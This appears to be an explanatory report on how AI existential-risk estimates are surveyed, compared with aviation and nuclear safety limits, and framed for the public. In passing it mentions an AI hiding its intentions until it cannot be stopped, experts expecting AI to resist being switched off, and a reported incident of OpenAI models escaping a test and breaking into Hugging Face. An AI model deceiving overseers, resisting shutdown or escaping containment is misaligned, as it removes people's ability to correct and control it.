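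The survey's forecasts of AI progress depended even more on wording. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable only by 2116. The two dates should be close, since doing an occupation just means doing its tasks, but they are 69 years apart.

A single summary figure also hides the spread. "Researchers put the risk at 5%" is true of the median, but between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A more informative sentence would be "Half of the researchers put the risk at 5% or more, and over a third put it at 10% or more."

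### Do probability questions manufacture precision?

Critics think these questions produce numbers that respondents never had in mind. The public polls support this argument, since changing the answer format moved the median from 2% to 1 in 30 million, though experts may be less easily swayed.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that asking experts for a prediction treats them as having privileged access to the future and hides their uncertainty and diversity. Their survey, run from University College London in June and July 2024, had 4,260 responses. In answer to an open question about the one thing that most worried them about AI, researchers most often named malicious use (11%), followed by misuse and misinformation. Only 3% named existential risk.

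That result corrects the impression that AI researchers think mostly about extinction, but it doesn't contradict the 5% median. A researcher who gives mass unemployment a 60% chance and extinction a 5% chance may well name jobs as the greatest worry. It is therefore accurate to say that only 3% of AI researchers are most worried about existential risk, but not that only 3% believe in it. Another 4% named alignment and control, a related worry that was counted separately. The answers are now more than two years old, and about 95% of the people invited didn't complete the survey.

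Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because many questions were written from the perspective of people who already feared extinction. Some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risk carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey's questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

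Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. In response to the charge that AI Impacts' funders had biased it, she pointed out that she had written a detailed case against the argument that AI will drive humanity extinct. Grace and her colleagues also warn in their paper that experts in a subject often forecast badly, and that the researchers they surveyed show signs of this.

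The assumption Dietterich objects to appears in some of the survey's questions, but not in the extinction question that O'Donovan and colleagues quote. Van Erven's objection is harder to address, because specifying a mechanism would make the question clearer but, judging by the survey's own results, would also raise the estimates.

The critics have a strong case against treating a survey's median as a measurement of the risk. Shendruk quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. Combining many hunches reduces the effect of individual quirks, but it can't supply evidence that none of the forecasters had.

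Numbers do, however, reveal differences in what researchers believe that words can hide. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, a gap of more than 160-fold. If both groups had written only that a catastrophe was "possible", nobody would have seen the disagreement. When asked about a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the groups gave 40% and 30%, so much of their dispute was evidently about how soon things might go wrong, and how badly.

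Surveyors can also ask experts which policies they favour instead of asking for probabilities. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. A legislator may find that easier to use than a p(doom), because researchers can support a slowdown whether their own estimate is 1% or 50%.

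### Checking forecasts before the event

The psychologist Philip Tetlock improved expert forecasting by having people make measurable predictions with deadlines, then waiting to see whether they came true. Harford (2026) observes in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is an unsatisfactory way to test a prediction that all humans will die.

Using smaller events partly avoids this problem. LEAP's harm event could happen in the next few years, and its experts gave a one in four chance that, if it happens by 2050, it will happen by 2031. The institute's automated dashboard, launched in September 2026, uses AI models to forecast losses ranging from a thousand lives or a billion pounds to 10% of the world's population. Harford reports that the models forecast a less than 0.5% chance of AI causing the largest loss by 2030 and a less than 5% chance by 2050.

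Someone who predicts small AI disasters accurately deserves more attention when predicting large ones, but only if the large ones have the same causes. A good record of predicting fraud or power cuts would be little evidence that someone can predict whether an AI will deliberately hide its intentions until nobody can stop it.

Readers can't resolve the disagreement just by asking which experts know most. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI specialists and found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research, and the most worried knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

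Field concludes that better explanation of the basic ideas would help. But the link could also run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Only about 10 of the 111 were safety researchers, and most of those 10 were recruited through one fellowship. Still, the two clusters may be more useful to a reporter than two percentages. Readers who see "Smith expects advanced AI to resist being switched off, and Jones doesn't" can tell what would have to be true for each estimate to be reasonable.

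### Ranges, disagreement and trust

Officials often worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming, presented either alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement that the true value might be somewhat higher or lower.

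People noticed the uncertainty whether it was given as a numerical range or a verbal statement. The range reduced trust in the number only slightly and had little effect on trust in its source. The verbal statement reduced trust more, possibly because readers couldn't tell how large the error might be. This is a good reason to write "10%, and possibly anywhere from 2% to 30%" rather than "about 10%, though this is very uncertain".

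We don't know how far the finding extends to p(doom). Government statisticians use an established method to count unemployed people, and their ranges are fairly narrow. Readers might see a range of 1–50% for human extinction as a sign of ignorance more than honesty, and they would have good reason to.

A range such as "experts put the risk at 1–20%" can also mean two different things. Each expert may consider anything from 1% to 20% plausible, or one group may be certain the risk is 1% and another certain it is 20%. In experiments by Michael Smithson (1999), people preferred sources that agreed on a vague account to sources that gave precise but conflicting ones, and thought the conflicting sources less trustworthy.

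Professionals also treat conflicting estimates differently from an agreed range. When Cabantous and colleagues (2011) asked American insurers to set premiums, the insurers charged more for floods and hurricanes if experts gave conflicting precise estimates than if experts agreed on a range. For house fires, they charged less. So visible disagreement doesn't always make people dismiss a risk, and it may make them more cautious about a catastrophe.

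In a survey experiment with about 1,000 Americans, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) found that even a modest amount of scientific dissent lowered support for environmental policy. Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed such research and similarly found that presenting experts as in conflict tended to hurt trust or credibility, while stating a numerical range usually did no harm and sometimes helped.

Although none of these experiments concerned AI, they suggest explaining a disagreement this large, and they don't justify hiding it. Before reporting that two experts disagree, a writer can check whether their estimates cover the same event, period and conditions, and report only the disagreement that remains after accounting for any differences. The writer can also report what the experts agree on. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic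 risks, including many who thought those risks were overstated.

### Stating how strong the knowledge is

For estimates that rest on little evidence, researchers who study risk assessment propose giving the probability together with a separate judgement of the knowledge that supports it. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) recommend this for AI in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*. Their paper is about hiring software, where they found that researchers reported results without any estimate of variability 75% of the time.

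The assessor first gives a probability, or a range if a single value would be too exact. Wilson and colleagues use the example of a 25–50% chance that a model produces inaccurate information, and explain it with coin flips. The error is at least as likely as getting two heads in two flips, and at most as likely as getting one head in one flip. The assessor then describes the data, methods and assumptions behind the estimate, and rates that knowledge as strong, moderate or weak.

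The ratings follow criteria by Flage and Aven (2009). Knowledge is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, plenty of reliable data exist, experts agree and the process is well understood. It is weak if the assumptions are greatly simplified, data are missing or unreliable, experts disagree or the process is poorly understood. The knowledge behind estimates of human extinction from AI would count as weak on nearly every point. That wouldn't necessarily be the assessor's fault, as Wilson and colleagues stress that a careful analysis of poor data still yields weak knowledge but may be better work than a careless analysis of good data.

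The rating matters because new evidence can change two identical probabilities by very different amounts. Suppose one engineer estimates a 10% failure rate from 100 failures in 1,000 trials, and another from 1 failure in 10. If each runs one more trial and it fails, the first estimate becomes 101 in 1,001, still about 10%, while the second becomes 2 in 11, or about 18%. A legislator who learns that an estimate rests on weak knowledge should expect it to change, and has more reason to pay for research before making a decision that would be hard to reverse. But the risk may be higher than the estimate as easily as lower, so weak knowledge isn't automatically a reason to wait.

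Wilson and colleagues describe some consensus among specialists that probabilities are more informative and trustworthy when accompanied by strength-of-knowledge judgements than by other statements of uncertainty. They also want researchers to test their proposed report card, since its effect on lay readers is not yet known. Some readers will probably take "weak knowledge" to mean "low risk". For example, they may read "There is weak evidence for a 10% chance of extinction" and conclude that the true chance is close to zero.

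American intelligence agencies already have a rule against this kind of confusion. Their directive ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a level of confidence in a judgement and the likelihood of an event in the same sentence. Applied to Hubinger's estimate, with a sentence on how others differ, the rule gives something like this:

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans by September 2036 at more than 10%. This is his personal judgement, not a test result or a calculation. The true risk could be much lower or much higher, because nothing like this has happened before and researchers disagree about how advanced AI would behave. Other researchers and forecasters, answering similar but not identical questions, have given figures from about 0.1% to over 99%.

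## Comparing AI risk with familiar risks and accepted safety limits

Many writers have tried to make Hubinger's 10% and similar estimates vivid by comparing them to the risk of a plane crash. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?*, a political newsletter (BrooklynDad_Defiant!, November 2026), made the same comparison with Hinton's 10–20%. Nearly everyone would refuse to board, and the comparison implies that they should reject advanced AI for the same reason.

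### The plane with a one in ten chance of crashing

The comparison with flying correctly shows that a 10% risk is large, although it can seem small because it leaves a 90% chance that nothing happens. UQ News (2026) puts the risk of dying on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million. At that rate, someone would have to take about 3.2 million flights, or two a day for more than 4,300 years, to face a 10% chance of dying in a crash.

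However, estimates of the risk of flying come from counting deaths and flights, while Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement. A passenger who heard "one in ten" at the gate would assume that engineers had found a fault, such as a cracked wing. The Axios version partly avoids this misunderstanding because it concerns future aircraft that Boeing doesn't yet know how to make safe.

The comparison also changes the period, from ten years in Hubinger's estimate to the few hours of a flight. If every flight had a 10% chance of crashing, someone who took ten flights would have a 65% chance of being in a crash.

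A passenger can also avoid a crash by staying at home, but nobody can opt out of human extinction, which if anything makes the AI risk harder to accept. The engineer Chauncey Starr, whom *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes as a pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis, estimated in 1969 that people accept risks they choose about a thousand times more readily than risks imposed on them. However, a country that stops developing AI is still exposed to the risk from AI developed elsewhere.

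Air travel and AI also differ in their benefits. A passenger on a plane with a 10% chance of crashing would gain only a quicker journey, and could take a safer plane. Supporters of advanced AI expect cures and much faster economic growth, so they might prefer to compare it to an operation with a 10% chance of killing a patient who would otherwise die. Many people would accept that risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how high a probability of doom a benevolent planner should tolerate in return for faster growth. In a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, the tolerable probability ranged from about one in three to far less, depending on how much people value extra income once they are already rich.

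A corrected version would be less catchy: "One engineer thinks a new kind of aircraft has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone on Earth within ten years, including people who never fly. It might also make us all much richer. Should the company keep building it?"

### Which comparisons people accept

*Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (Covello, Slovic and Sandman, 1988) was written to help the American chemical industry explain factory emissions to people who lived nearby. It sorts 14 kinds of comparison into five ranks, from those that even sceptical neighbours would find relevant to those likely to seem manipulative. The AI examples in this table are invented, except the one in the third row.

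| Rank | Kinds of comparison | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at another time, against a standard, or as estimated by someone else | "The company puts the risk at 1%, and outside evaluators put it at 4%." |
| 2 | Acting or not acting, alternative solutions, or the same risk elsewhere | "The risk is 2% with this safeguard and 4% without it." |
| 3 | Average and peak risk, or one cause and all causes of the same harm | "AI accounts for about 3 of the 5 percentage points in a forecast of extinction by 2100." |
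| 4 | Cost, benefit, or other risks from the same source | "Halving the risk would cost $10 million." |
| 5 | Unrelated risks | "Would you board a plane with these odds?" |

(The forecast in the third row comes from users of the prediction site Metaculus, as *The Economics of p(doom)* reported it in March 2026. It includes near-extinction.)

The manual's classic example of a bad comparison is a plant manager who tells a public meeting that the plant's emissions are less dangerous than the drive to the meeting. This implies that anyone who drives has lost the right to object. Covello and colleagues were mostly worried about comparisons that make a risk look small, whereas the aircraft comparison makes one look large. But an AI company would make the plant manager's mistake if it told people that its model was safer than their car.

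The ranking was based on experience, and experiments have not confirmed it. Roth and colleagues (1990) asked people to rate an example of each of the 14 kinds of comparison, as a factory manager might use it. They found no correlation between the ranking and any of seven measures of acceptability, and the comparison of unrelated risks did fairly well. Critics suggested that the scenario was too calm. Johnson (2003), in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?*, repeated the study with over 200 New Jersey residents and added an angrier scenario, but again found no correlation. People's preferences varied so widely that no single ranking could have fitted them. Sandman has since acknowledged that research hasn't supported all of the manual's advice, though he stands by its warning about the worst comparisons.

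The wording may be one reason for the good result. Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990), in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?*, point out that the example Roth's team tested was explicitly presented only as a way to give some perspective on the size of the risk. It wasn't used to argue that a small risk must be acceptable.

Slovic and colleagues then tested a comparison that did make that argument. They asked 117 people to act as jurors in the trial of a company that had supplied asbestos insulation to a school. All the jurors learned that three years at the school added 0.23 in a million to the lifetime risk of death. Those given no further information rated the risk 3.53 on average on a seven-point scale, and 54% found the company guilty. A second group also saw a table of everyday risks, in which eating peanut butter daily was nearly fifty times as dangerous, and heard an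 expert conclude that the school was safe. Their average rating was 2.48, and 30% found the company guilty.

A third group heard another expert reply that accepting one risk doesn't oblige anyone to accept a smaller one, and that the children had no choice about going to school. Their average was again 3.53, and 52% found the company guilty, so the objection had cancelled the whole effect of the comparison. Somebody will always raise such objections in a public argument about AI, so a comparison that works well in a speech may do little in a debate.

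Comparisons can also reduce support for a message. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that some people objected to the comparison, for example because war and pandemics seemed much bigger issues to ordinary people. The people who objected might still have supported action to reduce the risk from AI.

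### Risk ladders and micromorts

The jurors' table was a simple risk ladder, a list or chart that ranks risks by size so that readers can see where a new one fits. Sandman, Weinstein and Miller (1994) found that people considered a hazard in their home more threatening when the ladder showed it nearer the top, even when the level of risk was the same. A designer can therefore make any AI risk look worse by adding a few tiny risks below it.

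The jurors' table gave each risk as deaths per million people. A one in a million chance of death is called a micromort. The risk from asbestos was 0.23 micromorts and the risk from peanut butter was 11, which are easier to compare than 0.000023% and 0.0011%. A risk in micromorts still needs a stated time period. The asbestos figure covered three years of school, and the peanut butter figure covered a lifetime of eating it.

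Hubinger's 10% is 100,000 micromorts over ten years, or about 29 a day. In a country where 1% of people die each year, the average person already faces about 27 a day from all causes, so his estimate would roughly double that risk. This sounds much milder than the doomed aircraft comparison, although both use the same 10%. Micromorts count each person's risk separately, so they can't show that in an extinction everyone dies together. A disease certain to kill a tenth of humanity within ten years would also give the average person 100,000 micromorts.

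A UQ News article combined this kind of averaging with a comparison to aviation. It told Australians that, based on expert forecasts, the risk they face from AI is like five Dreamliners crashing every day. This matches the article's other figures. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, and the article puts the risk from AI at 4,000 times that or more. At 4,000 times, that is 600,000 deaths a year, or about 330 in each of five daily crashes. But everyone would see daily crashes and agree about them within a week. A small chance of an enormous disaster can leave no trace until the disaster happens, which is why experts can still disagree so much about it.

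### Accepted limits in other industries

Some industries have official limits on acceptable risk. The aviation and nuclear figures below come from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). The other two come from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive in 2001.

| Field | Harm | Limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion | Per flight-hour |
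| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Per plant, per year |
| British workplaces | Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 | Per worker, per year |
| British industrial sites | An accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 | Per site, per year |

British nuclear regulators also have a lower figure of 1 in a million, below which they consider the risk "broadly acceptable". Between the two figures, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). That means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

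Nobody can rank these limits by the numbers alone, because the units differ. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) restates the aviation limit as one catastrophic event in 114,155 plane-years, which is a billion hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year. This conversion assumes that a plane flies every hour of the year. For a plane that flies 3,500 hours a year, the limit is one event in about 286,000 plane-years.

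### An AI estimate and a nuclear limit in the same units

The British nuclear limit is the easiest to compare with Hubinger's estimate, because it is already a yearly risk of death for a member of the public. The conversion takes four steps:

1. Treat "more than 10%" as exactly 10%, and "within the next decade" as ten years.
2. Assume that the risk is the same every year. The chance of getting through all ten years is 0.9, so the chance of getting through one is 0.9^(1/10), or 0.9895. The yearly risk is 1 − 0.9895 = 0.0105, or about 1 in 95.
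3. Since extinction kills everyone, a particular person's yearly risk of dying in it is also 1 in 95. (This leaves out any AI disaster that kills only some people.)
4. Divide by the limit: 0.0105 / 0.0001 = 105.

On these assumptions, Hubinger's estimate is about 105 times the risk British regulators consider unacceptable from a nuclear plant. But that limit applies to a single plant, while the estimate covers AI as a whole. If ten companies contributed equally to the risk, each company's share would be about ten times the limit.

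The same method works for the two groups that the Forecasting Research Institute brought together in 2023, if we also assume that an "existential catastrophe" kills everyone.

| Estimate | Yearly risk | Multiple of the limit (1 in 10,000) | Multiple of "broadly acceptable" (1 in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: 10% in ten years | 1 in 95 | 105 | 10,500 |
| Concerned group: 20% by 2100 | 1 in 350 | 29 | 2,900 |
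| Sceptics: 0.12% by 2100 | 1 in 65,000 | 0.15 | 15 |

The sceptics' estimate, in the last row, is within the limit but 15 times the broadly acceptable level. By the standards of British nuclear safety, even someone who agrees with the sceptics should want developers to keep reducing the risk until further measures cost far more than they are worth.

Some estimates cannot go through these steps. AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave no date for its main extinction question, so the answers cannot be converted to a yearly risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean as 16.2% and the median as 5%, so a writer would also have to choose which to use.

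### Proposals for AI risk thresholds

AI companies rarely say how much risk they would accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that the capability thresholds they use instead often lack the safety margins that the EU's code of practice calls for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 7% on setting a risk tolerance because readers had to infer the tolerance from descriptions of dangerous capabilities. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that no major jurisdiction has set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, and calls for public deliberation on what they should be.

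Koessler and colleagues suggest that a risk threshold could require that the chance of criminals using a model to cause a stated amount of damage not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. They don't want such a rule to decide releases by itself, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable and a company could produce a low estimate to stay under the threshold. They would use it mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company would first choose an acceptable level of risk, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level.

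In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts about this and other approaches in autumn 2024. Of the 379 people they invited, 166 took part, each rating up to 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Mean |
|---|---|
| There should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about releasing a model | 1.22 |
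| Between acceptable and unacceptable risk, the ALARP rule should apply | 0.90 |
| Limits from other industries may not suit AI | 0.82 |
| Risk thresholds should draw on limits from other industries | 0.61 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should strictly rule out release | 0.00 |
| Risk thresholds should reflect the risks people accept in everyday life | −0.02 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

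The surveyed experts wanted a risk threshold but were neutral about making it binding, mainly because they didn't trust current estimates. They mildly favoured borrowing limits from other industries but doubted that those limits would suit AI. They were also neutral about Starr's approach of inferring acceptable risk from what people already do. Thirty-two percent neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical, the highest such share for any statement. Schuett and colleagues caution that the survey had no question about whether thresholds are a good idea, and may have implied that they are.

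Experts from the nuclear, aviation and AI industries discussed the same problem at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The OECD's account, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, has a section headed "Beware the analogy". Some participants said that advanced AI is new, keeps changing and has too many uses for anyone to estimate its risks as engineers do for an aircraft. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

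In the survey behind the UQ News article, 94% of the 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. This standard is demanding, but it doesn't determine the numerical limit. Suppose a conversation with an AI model counted as a flight, with a 1 in 30 million risk of death. A billion conversations a day would then kill about 12,000 people a year, compared with about 150 for airlines. The survey result also doesn't show how much delay or expense people would accept to reach that standard.

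### The value judgement inside a number

Participants at the Paris summit warned that thresholds are full of value judgements, and that a precise probability can conceal them. Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour, for example, rests on a judgement that new aircraft should be no more dangerous than old ones. According to European regulators' guidance, earlier airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and about a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems. This gave a target of one in ten million per flight-hour for all such failures together. The regulators then assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the target equally among them, which gave a limit of one in a billion for each.

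For AI, the choice between two British limits would matter more than any expert's estimate. The nuclear limit protects each individual, and Hubinger's estimate is 105 times that limit. The limit for industrial sites concerns accidents that kill at least 50 people. If the tolerable frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 8 billion deaths would be about 1 in 800 billion a year, and his estimate would be more than 8 billion times that. Choosing between the limits requires deciding whether a risk of everyone dying together is worse than the same risk to each person separately, which can't be settled by estimating probabilities.

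Koessler and colleagues accept that such judgements are hard, and list several more, including how much to value future generations. But they argue that companies already make these judgements whenever they release a model. In their example, a company that releases a model accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon. If the company never states that figure, it has still accepted the risk, but outsiders can't object that 0.01% is too high.

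A writer can address both concerns by giving the number and explaining who chose it and what they were weighing. For instance, a writer could say, "British regulators consider a nuclear plant too dangerous if a member of the public has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of being killed by it. Even below that level, they require further safety measures unless the cost is out of all proportion to the benefit. No major government has chosen an equivalent number for AI."

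## Framing, shared targets and support for policy

Governments are unlikely to adopt a limit on AI risk unless enough people want one. A campaign can build that support with a frame that appeals to many people, such as children's safety. It can also offer a number that different groups adopt for their own reasons, as island states, city governments and large companies have done with 1.5°C of warming. Research on communicating AI risk has dealt almost entirely with frames. The best evidence on shared numbers comes from climate policy, and it suggests that people may agree on a number and still not act on it.

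### Jobs, children and extinction

The most direct comparison of frames comes from the Seismic Foundation, which works to raise public concern about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,063 Americans, conducted on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The survey tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one they saw four of the messages at random and picked the most and the least compelling.

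A message scores above zero if people pick it as the best of the four more often than as the worst. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction scored lowest. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

The top and bottom of this ranking are more reliable than the middle. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one message, in which a user describes an AI therapist that made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme would have averaged about zero. The three messages about children all did similarly well, so that result doesn't depend on any one message. Extinction was the worst theme in every demographic group according to the paper's abstract, but in the text it ranks worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six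 among people aged 18 to 24.

The test has other limits. The researchers behind it work for campaigning and policy organisations, and they argue in the same paper for a campaign built on jobs and children. A forced choice also only ranks the messages, so all 18 might be persuasive, or none. The test measured which messages people preferred, not what they would do. In Seismic's own focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The test also did not measure understanding, and someone can find a message about jobs compelling without learning what a compute threshold does.

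Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers that have no link to their own lives, though they acknowledge that they inferred this from other fields. Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, tested whether people are more alarmed when the danger sounds closer in time. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, they told three randomly chosen groups of Americans in March 2024 that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The people who read the early date were not significantly more alarmed than those who read a late one. A message about jobs may therefore work because readers can picture losing one, and adding a date such as "by 2028" may do little.

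### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Critics of extinction messages often make a stronger complaint, that these messages draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three randomised experiments with 10,800 people, nearly all American and the rest British. Some people read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was or how much it would matter.

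The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result on the edge of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment did not replicate this result, and in the first, the extinction headlines slightly raised concern about present harms.

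These experiments also support part of Seismic's ranking, though they used a different method and were run by researchers who were not campaigning. Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read.

Having people read five headlines once can't show whether years of coverage would change what governments and funders work on. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, noting that the experiments leave open effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the argument that talk of extinction distracts institutions from present harms. One step in that argument is that such talk increased hype and investment in AI. The paper suggests a simpler order of events, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment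 and the faster development then led to more worry about extinction. Even if the talk did increase investment, someone would still have to show that the investment took attention from present harms.

### A talk, a focus group and a real incident

A longer and more personal argument may change people's views in a way that headlines can't. In March 2026 Nate Soares, MIRI's president, presented the case at Harvard that advanced AI would kill everyone, then answered counterarguments from physicist Greg Kestin and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares and Kestin wrote, compares 89 people's answers before and after the hour-long event. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

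People answered by choosing one of seven ranges, which the study records by their midpoints, so the median's move up by one range, from "40–60%" to "60–80%", appears as a 20-point rise. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

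The event had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their starting median was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, although the Harvard question also told people to assume that companies would face little outside interference. Some may have given a higher number out of politeness. The result is still more encouraging for people who explain AI risk than AI Impacts' polls, in which written arguments barely changed the average. An hour with a speaker who answers objections differs from reading a paragraph on a screen, but it is much harder to provide to millions of voters.

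An account of an actual event may spread more easily than a warning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In July, the researchers used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to argue that catastrophic risks were worth worrying about. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, the researchers replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Most people in the groups had never heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and dangers that had seemed like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

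The focus groups were small, and the August script differed in other ways, such as admitting that the subject sounded like science fiction and dropping a weak argument that AI makes people stupid. So the incident may not fully explain the result. But distrust of the messenger is probably part of the explanation, since a national poll in September found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

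In the first round, people also supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, campaigners for testing or incident reporting may not need to convince anyone that extinction is likely.

### Support depends on the alternative

Polls suggest that most Americans already favour AI safety rules, although the size of the majority varies with the question. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings. The largest differences came from changing the options people had to choose between.

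| Proposal | Alternative offered | Support for the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% |
| Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with AI rules | 38% |

An advocate of a ban could truthfully report 63% support and an opponent 21%, from the same people on the same day. The institute interprets the 63% more as a rejection of the unregulated option than as support for a ban, which seems right. A poll result is therefore hard to interpret unless the report states which alternative respondents were offered. The highest figure in the survey, 86% support for a guaranteed off switch on the most powerful systems, came from a question that asked only whether people agreed or disagreed and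 offered no rival policy.

Measured support also depends on whether the question presents both sides. When Rethink Priorities asked in April 2023 about pausing some AI research, it mentioned that other technology leaders disagreed with the proposal, and 51% supported a pause. YouGov had found between 58% and 61% support.

People can also support policies that don't fit together. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults published by the Future of Life Institute, found nearly three-quarters in favour of slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause. The three most popular approaches were heavy regulation, regulation like that for medicines, and regulation like that for software. American regulators must approve a medicine before a company sells it, whereas most software needs no approval. Many respondents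 were probably endorsing rules in general, so legislators shouldn't treat such answers as a mandate for any particular numerical threshold.

Support is also broad but not urgent. AI has low salience, the political science term for how highly people rank an issue among important problems. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents expected extinction but didn't rank AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who expected extinction and did. Roughly two-thirds of those who ranked AI in their top two must therefore have had some other reason. Rounding makes this estimate rough, but it fits Seismic's finding that other worries do more to mobilise people.

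A frame can help turn such worries into a coalition if it appeals to groups that usually disagree. *UK Compass*, an undated British message test, found that reining in the power of technology billionaires was the only frame tested that appealed to both Green and Reform voters, who are at opposite ends of British politics. Most Reform voters preferred it to a pro-business frame. This is again a preference between two messages, and people who agree that billionaires have too much power may still disagree on where to set a compute threshold.

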